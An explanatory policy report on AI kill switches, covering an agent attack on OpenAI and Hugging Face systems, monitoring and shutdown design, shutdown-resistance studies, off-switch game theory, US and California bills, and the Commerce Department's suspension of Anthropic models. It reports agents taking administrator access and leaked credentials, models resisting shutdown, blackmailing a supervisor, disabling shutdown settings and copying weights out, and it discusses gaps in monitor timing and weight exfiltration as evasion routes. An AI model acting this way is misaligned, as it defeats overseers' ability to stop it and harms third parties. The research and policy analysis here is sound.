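It also stopped much more than the hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause on frontier models in its research clusters, covering any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume, which took far longer than stopping them. On August 18, four weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, many jobs involving its new Astra model were still on hold.

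Before it disclosed the attack, OpenAI had also suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had not caught, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It restored limited access after adding monitoring and giving users more control. Both episodes are good evidence that a developer can stop a model it runs in-house, but weaker evidence that it can stop a product millions of customers depend on.

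### Why there is no single plug

A popular model runs as many identical copies on thousands of chips, often in several data centres and sometimes on machines that the developer rents from a cloud company. If one building loses power, software sends the work to another, so cutting the power in one place may not stop the model. A full shutdown requires a reliable record of every location and a command that reaches all of them.

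*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, published in November 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the levels at which someone could intervene. These range from the chips and buildings, through the network, to the software that lets a model act. Each level has an owner, who may not be the model's developer, and allows narrow or broad measures. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or shut down the whole site.

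The right measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can block that customer's access. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader measures by different companies. Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to establish where an incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. Answering those questions during an emergency could take longer than the shutdown.

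In the July attack, the agents were active on the systems of OpenAI, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, but nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that the models were running anywhere except on OpenAI's own machines. Stopping inference there stopped the agents everywhere. Stopping them would have been harder if they had copied their weights to an outside server and started the model there, because OpenAI would have needed to find that server and persuade or compel its owner to stop the model.

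The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, but this does not delete the copies that other people already have and may have modified or passed on. Stolen weights raise the same problem, and the developer may not know about the theft. Such copies can then be stopped only through whoever supplies the chips, electricity and network connection. A large model needs a lot of hardware, which makes it easier to find than a stolen document, but this helps less as smaller models become more capable.

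Vermeer has also explored "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system. Hall calls this approach far more speculative than cutting power or network connections. It would also release another autonomous agent onto other people's computers, where its developer might struggle to control it.

### What companies have built

OpenAI's response to the July attack is the most detailed shutdown system that a developer has publicly described. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and its written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding a concern. The most serious alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. The staff then have 30 minutes to rule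 out a false alarm or pause the activity.

An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the monitors first detected it. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, live Hugging Face credentials appeared on the agents' message board on July 11, 26 minutes after secrets first leaked from a Hugging Face server. OpenAI's estimate of more than a day's warning depends on the monitors detecting the earlier, less conspicuous activity, because an alert at the moment of the break-in might have come too late.

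The rule about false alarms may matter more than the speed. It would have required the staff who let the evaluation continue in June to show that nothing was wrong, which is harder than deciding that the problem looked minor. The rule would still fail if tired responders got used to calling every alarm false, which is more likely if the monitors raise many false alarms.

OpenAI is also building tools to halt evaluations company-wide by type of job, agent or test, and a way to end a run automatically if nobody responds to an alert. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company described its work on automated shutdown in a letter to Greg Casar and Doris Matsui on September 2. At that point, people still decided whether to shut down a run. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for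 the inference it covers. In August, the company required this monitoring for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and for all tool use by Astra.

Axios reports that automated monitoring has missed some harmful behaviour in tests. A shutdown system that depends on an alert will fail whenever monitoring doesn't send one, no matter how quickly the system can act once alerted.

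Other companies control what an agent can reach. MuleSoft says the kill order from its Agent Kill Switch "holds, even if the agent tries to evade it." Blocking credentials should work well for an office agent that can act only through accounts its employer gave it, but it would be less effective against an agent that finds credentials elsewhere. In July the agents found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset. A product that manages one company's credentials could not have cancelled those tokens, because they belonged to other people.

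### Chips that run only with permission

A control built into the chips could still work after a developer had lost track of its model. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would need a valid "operating license" to run. A chip would stop when its license expired, whoever owned it and whatever model it was running. The center said versions of the technology already existed but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

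Two years later this was still a proposal. In September 2026 Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, described a similar idea to Hall, in which each data-centre chip would stop unless it received a permission message from the authorities every minute. A rogue system couldn't keep itself running by blocking these messages, as it could by blocking a stop command. But an ordinary network failure could also switch off a data centre full of harmless work, unless the chips allowed a longer delay.

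According to Axios, the think tank said that countries with access to these chips would also have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge AI chips contained the mechanism. Chips already in data centres would presumably run without it unless their makers could add it through an update. For some years, authorisation could slow the spread of a stolen model to new hardware but would probably not stop it from running on older chips.

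### Do models resist being turned off?

A model running on a server can't prevent an engineer from cutting the power unless it has a way to interfere. Agents with software tools may have one, such as the administrator access that some agents gained at OpenAI in July. Researchers have therefore tested whether models interfere with a shutdown when they can, and whether they stop when told to.

The best-known experiment is a 2025 study by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, summarised in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026). The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and each model ran a command to fetch the next problem. Partway through, a notice warned the model that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and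 GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the study, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

When the user instructed the models to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when it was told to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when it was told that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

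Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during the same kind of test and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. The reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle. When they told the model explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting, and the same wording also stopped the resistance in o3 and o4-mini. When they instead asked the models to shut down only after finishing, so that the two instructions no longer conflicted, the models complied every time.

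Thorstad mentions another variation that counts against a survival instinct. Resistance also disappeared when the researchers explained that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable one. A system that valued its own existence should have resisted harder.

Critics in the discussion below the post accepted much of this but disagreed about its importance. They argued that an AI that blocks a shutdown so it can finish its work is doing exactly what theorists of AI risk predicted. Nearly any goal is harder for an AI to achieve once it has been switched off, so it could keep finding the same reason to resist without ever caring about itself. Adding a sentence to the instructions fixes one case, but developers can't foresee them all. The post's defenders answered that if a developer can reliably set such priorities in plain language, the problem is much more manageable than it would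 be with an AI that had fixed aims of its own.

When somebody is trying to stop a dangerous system, whether it stops matters more than why it might not, but the reason affects which remedy will work. Clearer instructions should help with a model that misunderstands its priorities, but would be poor protection against one that understands them and has another goal. The maths experiment is good evidence of misunderstanding, but provides little evidence about whether models have other goals.

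Thorstad gives four reasons for not treating the Palisade results as strong evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The experiment used only one task, the task involved no serious harm, most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from Grok 4, and further clarification eliminated that remaining resistance. The point about harm is the hardest to answer, because a model might behave differently if it understood that continuing would kill people. The point about clarification is less reassuring in practice, because the person stopping an agent in an emergency may not have written its original instructions and won't have time to try several wordings.

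Other experiments are harder to explain as confusion about instructions. In one that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional company emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In a passage quoted in the discussion of the DeepMind post, Anthropic reports that most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would have had the same aims. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from self-preservation, bad reasoning or suspicion of an obviously contrived situation.

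*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, found that models would also protect other models. All the models tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, sometimes misbehaved to preserve themselves or another model, for example by changing system settings to disable a shutdown or by copying weights out of their environment. Nobody had assigned them this goal, so unfinished work can't be the whole explanation. The finding is a particular concern for developers that use one AI to monitor another.

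### A larger test with newer models

The broadest recent evidence comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026). The method is to cut off a recording of an agent at work partway through, insert a request to stop, and record what a model does next. The model can stop, ask for a delay, refuse, or check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. The researchers tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for 63,000 tests in total.

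Most models stopped most of the time. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of responses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix; 1.4% on SWE-chat, a set of real developers' recorded sessions; and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Outright refusals were slightly less common than these figures suggest. In SWE-chat, for example, more than a sixth of the failures came from models that agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

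The researchers also ran a version without the signature check. In a further test they hid stop requests inside files and database results, as an attacker might, where the correct response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 show how these two aims conflict:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a planted request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
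| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 always stopped when it could verify who sent the request. Without that check, it ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests but obeyed almost no fake ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all genuine requests but also most fake ones. Training agents to obey any message telling them to stop would make them easy for strangers to disable. Signatures that let a model verify the sender largely remove the tradeoff between obeying genuine requests and rejecting fake ones, and a law could require signatures without resolving debates about AI models' motives.

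Models sometimes failed to stop even with verification, and in SWE-chat about 61% of these failures came after the signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models explained that the work was nearly done or that the task came first. When Kimi was warned that it was about to exhaust its computing budget and must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Without the signature check, the agent carried on without refusing in 385 of the 502 cases where it failed to stop, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

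Grok 4.6 did far better in these tests than Grok 4 did in the Palisade study, but the tests are too different to show that xAI fixed the problem. Palisade's models had to let a script run, while the models in the newer tests had to stop themselves. The newer tests also replayed recorded work and, on the two benchmarks, did not execute the models' commands, so they measured whether models were willing to stop, not whether they could prevent a shutdown.

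If a company sent a stop request to a million agents and only 0.3% ignored it, 3,000 would still be working. Developers should not rely on such requests when they can end the processes directly. A request is still useful because an agent that complies can first finish writing a file or hand over a task, whereas an abrupt cut-off might leave a customer's system half changed.

### The off-switch game

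Computer scientists have also asked whether designers could give an AI a reason to preserve people's ability to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) proposes an answer using a simple mathematical model of a human and a robot. The robot moves first and has three options. It can take a particular action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether it should take the action. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good the action would be.

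Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows the true value will allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6 on average. The robot therefore does best by letting the human decide whether to switch it off.

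*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states the general rule as a formula for the robot's incentive to wait:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the value of the action to the human, π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of that value, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The first part is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the higher of the expected values of acting at once and switching off. In the example, Δ is 6 − 0 = 6. The robot has an incentive to wait as long as Δ is not negative.

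The result weakens as the robot becomes more certain. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, waiting for a perfectly informed human gains it nothing, and any chance that the human will wrongly refuse makes waiting worse than acting. Human error also weakens the result. If the chance of a good outcome is 90% instead of 60%, acting at once is worth +7 and waiting for an informed human is worth +9. But if the human makes the wrong choice one time in five, waiting is worth only +6.8, so the robot disables the switch even though it is trying to serve the human's interests.

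A rational human doesn't guarantee that an AI will defer, either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that helps someone delete files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. If the assistant always asked before running the code, a human with the older version would do best to refuse, because code for the newer version might crash the computer. But refusing would also block older code that would have worked. In such cases, the best joint plan can have the assistant sometimes act without asking, based on what only it knows.

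The game's biggest assumption, however, is that the robot wants what the human wants. The agents in July were trying to get an answer to a test, and nothing in their training guaranteed that they would treat a human's decision to stop them as useful information. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who also worked on *ShutdownMod*, has studied agents that have no built-in concern for what humans want. As Thorstad explains, Thornley proved that under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to keep an off button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed.

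One of those assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. A developer could try to train a model that does care about tampering. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. He also warns that the proposed technical methods for making agents easy to shut down reduce their performance considerably, which would give a developer in a race a reason to avoid those methods.

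### What a legal duty could change

A law could help most with ordinary neglect. A company might have no complete record of where its model runs, no single command that reaches every copy, or nobody on duty overnight who is authorized to shut the model down. Regular drills would expose all of these problems, and a regulator could check the results without understanding how the model works. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies in place "have no prayer in a kill switch system".

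The law could also require developers to put shutdown controls on machines that their models can't reach, and to test before release whether agents obey a verified request to stop. These measures would make it less likely that an agent with stolen administrator credentials, like those in July, could also disable the switch, but they would not prove that a much more capable system would obey.

Companies' reluctance to use a kill switch is harder to overcome by law. Vermeer thinks they lack the incentive to use one even where building it is trivial. Penalties can create that incentive once somebody knows about the danger, but they do little while the company believes nothing is wrong, as OpenAI did in June. A duty to monitor would help in such cases, but only with problems that monitors can detect.

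No duty on the developer would stop a copy of the model that has left the developer's control. If someone steals the weights and runs them abroad, even a flawless switch used within seconds would cut off only the company's own customers.

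## Which systems a mandate would cover, and what a shutdown would cost

Rand Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription software. That depends on how a bill defines a covered system, meaning an AI system that must meet the bill's requirements.

### What "advanced" could mean

According to The Express Tribune, Kennedy described a duty on anyone selling "an advanced AI model". A 2020 federal law already defines artificial intelligence very broadly, as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A program that warns a doctor about a dangerous combination of drugs arguably qualifies because it makes recommendations, even if it only looks up rules that pharmacists wrote. A search engine also qualifies because it predicts which pages a user wants.

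If Kennedy's bill relied on that definition, only the word "advanced" would limit which AI systems it covered. "Advanced" could mean better than most AI on the market, a standard that would shift every few months. It could also mean built with the techniques behind modern chatbots, which would include small models that a hospital can run on one computer. A software company would struggle to predict which meaning a court would choose. Paul's objection is therefore sound if the bill leaves the term undefined.

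### The House bill's limits

The draft House bill starts from the same broad definition but covers only systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, valued at the prevailing market price of cloud computing. Because the draft uses the market price, a company with its own data centres can't stay under the threshold by reporting low internal costs.

The company, counting its affiliates, must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and it must offer the technology to others through a hosted service, a "programmatic interface" (a connection that lets other software use the model) or something similar. The draft exempts anyone who operates or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

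These limits would spare doctors and also most companies that sell prescription software, since few of them earn $500 million from it.

Paul's worry about search engines is better founded. Google uses its Gemini models to write answers above its search results, and the draft can cover a company that "operates a system that incorporates such technology". Google would probably need to be able to turn off the written answers, but this is a fairly light burden because the ordinary list of links could keep working. It would be harder to determine how much of a search engine's advertising revenue comes "from" the model, and the draft has no rule for doing so.

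The limits could also change. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describes what the bill would "initially" cover, but the homeland security secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the systems' capabilities, and the need to cover work that could advance AI in areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the draft doesn't restrict how low the secretary could set the limits, so Paul could still call the mandate open-ended.

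### A worked example

Engineers commonly estimate the computing used in training as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers in a model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the model.

Take an imaginary model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

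6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

That is just over the threshold in Josh Hawley's testing bill, which Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives as 10^26 operations. The House bill sets its threshold in dollars, so the calculation also needs a price. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, and costs $2.50 an hour. The training run would then take about 83 million chip-hours and cost about $208 million, which is well above the House threshold.

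Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, would be below it. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or about $66 million at the same price. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released later that year, took far fewer operations to train. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the smaller number belongs in the formula. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

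| Model | Training operations | Cost at $2.50 per chip-hour | Sanders and Casar's pause (10^25) | House bill ($100 million) | S. 2938 (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model | 1.2 × 10^26 | $208 million | Above | Above | Above |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | $66 million | Above | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6 million | Below | Below | Below |

At $4 an hour, Llama's training would have cost about $105 million, exceeding the House threshold. The secretary's choice of price could therefore determine whether the bill covers a borderline model. The draft doesn't specify whether to use the price on the day of training or the current one, so an unchanged model might drop out of coverage if prices later fell.

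The formula also leaves out much of the computing that goes into a modern model, such as later training in which an agent practises tasks and earns rewards. The draft counts computing used in "developed" systems, which probably includes that later training and may include failed experiments. Developers would want CISA to clarify what counts before they had to calculate their totals.

### What the limits miss

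DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests when it came out, but by this estimate it cost a small fraction of $100 million to train. Developers can also cheaply give a small model some of a large model's abilities by training it on the large model's output. Cost is still a reasonable guide to which models are most capable at a given moment, but it becomes a poorer guide to danger as training gets cheaper.

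The draft is also hard to apply to products built on another firm's model. A company that sells a coding agent may rent the model but run the software that gives the agent its tools and passwords. If the company earns $500 million from the agent, the draft could require it to be able to stop inference on its supplier's machines. In practice, the company could stop sending requests to the model and cut off its own customers, which would usually be enough. A smaller company would have no duty, even though its agents might have access to the same kinds of systems. The model's developer could suspend that company's account, but might not know what the agents were doing.

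Whether the bill covers internal models depends on how one reads the phrase "such technology". On a strict reading, the bill covers a system only if the company operates it, sells it and earns $500 million from that same system. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* roughly follows this reading, describing companies with that much revenue "from a model". The bill would then not cover the prototype behind most of the damage at Hugging Face.

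Many new products would also be exempt in their first months, when developers know least about how the products behave in public. A model released in July 2026 had no revenue in 2025, so the duty could not apply to it before January 2027. If its developer replaced it before it had earned $500 million in any calendar year, the duty would never apply.

On a looser reading, a company that qualifies through one product owes the duty for every system it has above the computing threshold. The text's definition of "covered technology" gives this reading some support because it does not mention sales or release. This reading also makes far more sense as policy. But in a CNBC interview that his office republished, Rep. Ted Lieu spoke of needing to shut a model down "after you complete your model", which suggests that he had finished products in mind. Under either reading, the duty would not apply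 to a company that trained an enormous model and sold nothing.

### Open-weight models

Lieu said in the same interview, on August 6, that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. The draft doesn't explicitly exempt them, but it seems to exclude them because it covers only companies that offer their technology through a hosted service or similar mechanism. Putting a file online for others to download probably doesn't count. Publishing weights also brings in little money directly, so a developer that did only that might never earn $500 million from the model.

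However, Lieu's statement goes further than the text. A cloud company that runs a published model on its own servers and charges customers to use it is operating the model and offering it as a hosted service. If the model cost enough to train and the hosting earned $500 million, the draft would appear to cover the cloud company, even though it would not cover the developer who published the weights.

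Once other people hold copies of a model, a shutdown duty can do little more than require each company to stop the copies it runs. If twenty companies host the model, the government would need twenty orders, and only the largest hosts would be subject to them. Marlin, a critic of the bill quoted in Computer Weekly, said it "controls providers, not crime" because criminals could run open or foreign copies beyond the reach of any US order.

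Lieu called open-weight models "a difficult problem" but didn't rule out making them "part of the alert system" later. Under that approach, a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw might have to warn the government and the companies known to host the model. A warning would help hosts who want to cooperate, but it would also identify the model to people who might download it because of the flaw.

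The secretary could try to cover open-weight developers by rule, since the draft lists how a company releases its weights as a factor to consider. But a rule could sensibly require them to stop only the copies they control. If it required them to stop every copy, no developer could comply, and the rule would effectively ban publishing large models. To prevent the release of dangerous weights, a government would do better to act before publication, as S. 2938 does.

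The gap is becoming more serious. According to CNBC's report of the interview, officials and companies were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which were quickly catching up with American frontier models. If they catch up, the House bill would apply to some of the world's most capable models but not to others of nearly the same ability.

### California's earlier attempt

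California's legislature faced these drafting problems two years before Congress did. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that WGCU News (2024) described as potentially the most far-reaching AI regulation in the country. The bill would have made companies liable for certain harms and required them to have a kill switch. PYMNTS's *Newsom Vetoes Controversial CA AI Bill* reports that it applied to models costing more than $100 million. The final text also set a minimum of more than 10^26 operations, and it calculated cost using prices at the start of training, so a model would remain covered if prices later fell.

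Under the bill, a developer could not begin training until it was able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and modified versions of it, as long as the developer controlled them. This is clearer than the House draft, which requires companies to be able to "shut down" a system but doesn't define the term. The bill's definition also plainly included unreleased models, so it would have applied to a research prototype above the threshold.

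Wiener added the words about control in a June 2024 amendment that narrowed the duty. The earlier wording seemed to require developers to shut down copies in other people's hands, and programmers who work with open-weight models objected that developers could not do that. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still argued that August that people would hesitate to build on a model if somebody might switch it off. The amendment had already largely answered her objection for anyone running their own copy, but the objection remained fair for customers who used the developer's servers.

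Legal Dive reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk endorsed it. Much of the opposition was about liability rather than the kill switch.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He called it "well-intentioned" but objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. The first objection is a reason to cover more models and the second to require less of those covered, but both are fair criticisms of judging danger by size, and both also apply to the House bill.

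A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* calls a "pared down version" of the vetoed bill. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and doesn't require a kill switch. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), it created a way to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, protected whistleblowers, and introduced a civil penalty that the attorney general can enforce.

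SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It counts the whole company's revenue, so a new model from an established developer is not exempt in its first year. Large developers must also assess the risk of catastrophe from models they use only internally. Congress could adopt both provisions without making the House bill broader for small companies.

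Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch in September 2026, two days after Paul blocked Kennedy's request. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported on September 18 that the governor had responded to alarm over rogue AI by reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order asked experts to consider a shutoff and independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, but did not require a shutoff. Mills (2026), in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, identifies it as Executive Order N-9-26 and says state agencies also had to recommend ways to place independent verification organisations inside AI companies.

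Newsom released wide-ranging recommendations on November 18, two days after the deadline. LAist's headline, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), suggests a power to block the release of dangerous models, which would go further than shutting down models already running. A binding duty would still require legislation or new rules. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so most of that work will fall to the next governor.

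### What users would lose

A kill switch has little effect on users until someone activates it. The disruption then depends on how many people rely on the model, how long it stays off, and what they can use instead. Accidental outages give a rough idea of how much that disruption can vary.

On June 10, 2025, ChatGPT and other OpenAI services failed for many users for more than ten hours after a routine update cut a large number of servers off from the network. Most people were merely inconvenienced and could wait or try a competitor. A failure at Amazon's cloud business on October 20, 2025, did more damage. A fault in the system that directs traffic to a database in its Virginia data centres disrupted Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, several British banks and other services for about 15 hours. Few of those banks' customers could have known that they depended on computers in Virginia. Similarly,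 a company might not know that one of its suppliers relies on a particular AI model until the model stops.

The costliest example began on July 19, 2024, when the security firm CrowdStrike released a faulty update. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but it had already crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff had to repair many by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at about a third of the roughly 2,200 American hospitals whose networks they could observe, including in some systems used directly in patient care.

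Turning off an AI model should do less harm than the CrowdStrike failure did, because a hospital's computers and records would keep working. Many hospitals use language models to draft notes and summarise records, which staff can do themselves, but more slowly. The harm would be greater where a model has replaced people instead of helping them. A company that uses AI agents for its customer service can't quickly rehire a call centre's staff. The CrowdStrike failure also showed that recovery can take far longer than the fault itself.

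A deliberate shutdown may also last much longer than an accidental outage, because engineers who have stopped a dangerous model must find out what went wrong before restoring it. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted from June 12 to July 1, according to Tom's Hardware. A hospital can get through a one-day outage with extra staff, but it would need other software for one lasting nearly three weeks. If every customer of a popular model looked for a replacement at once, the remaining developers might not have enough chips to serve them.

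### Doing less than a full shutdown

Throttling keeps a service running, but it can harm some users as much as a shutdown. If customers send a model 100 requests a minute and its developer cuts capacity to 50, the queue grows by 50 requests a minute. After an hour, 3,000 requests are waiting, and a new one takes another hour to reach the front. That delay hardly matters for an overnight billing job, but it makes the model useless to a nurse who needs a summary before an operation.

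The developer could serve hospitals first. If hospitals sent 10 of the 100 requests, they would notice no delay, and everyone else would share the remaining capacity of 40 requests. But the developer would need to collect information before an emergency about which requests come from hospitals, and many of those requests arrive through software companies that serve all kinds of customers.

Turning off one capability often makes more sense than a full shutdown. An agent breaks into other companies' computers by running code and using the internet. If a public model started doing this, its developer could disable those tools and leave the model answering questions. Automated programming would stop, but a doctor could still get a summary. When one customer is causing the trouble, suspending that account disrupts even less. Both measures require somebody to know where the danger lies. If nobody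 does, a full shutdown followed by a gradual return is safer, and OpenAI took roughly that course with its research models after the July attack.

Marlin complained that nobody had defined what happens "when a false alarm takes down something critical". The House draft calls for someone to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as SB 1047 did, but neither guarantees a hospital any warning. The House draft requires notice to users, but that notice could come after the model stops. Even ten minutes' warning would let staff save their work and switch to a backup.

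The backup could be an earlier version of the same model, as the House draft suggests. This would work well only if the earlier version didn't have the same fault. The earlier version may also respond differently to the same instructions, so a hospital would need to test it with its own software beforehand.

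## Who should decide on a shutdown, and by what standard

The US government has already caused one worldwide shutdown of leading AI models, without a kill switch law. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered the company to block access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

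### The June suspension

Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the danger in any detail, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do something its safeguards are meant to block.

Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the two sides described the jailbreak very differently. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated it. He said that the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that the government resorted to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

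Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said that narrow jailbreaks existed for every safeguard in the industry, including its own, so withdrawing models on this basis would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

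Anthropic and the government agreed that somebody had got past a safeguard, but disagreed about how much additional harm this made possible. A neutral tester could have investigated that by giving the same task to competing models. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but it had a stake in the result. The government published neither its order nor its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

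CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, said the shutdown gave customers no warning or transition period, hurt people who used the models to defend computer networks, and angered Europeans. Fortune (2026) reported that customers could still use Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The suspension was therefore less disruptive than a shutdown of everything the company sold, although businesses that needed the newer models' abilities might still have had to look elsewhere. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls also encourage other countries to develop alternatives to American technology.

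On June 26 the department let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls completely on June 30, and access returned on July 1. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four colleagues complained in their letter that the department and Anthropic had negotiated this outcome in private. Other developers therefore learned little about what might get a model suspended or what they would have to do to restore access.

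### A power without rules

The government has not published the legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks Commerce most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which it administers under a 2018 law. These rules cover technology as well as physical goods, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

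Commerce can apply the rules to one company immediately, without first inviting public comment, by sending it an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. According to Rozenshtein, the order was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

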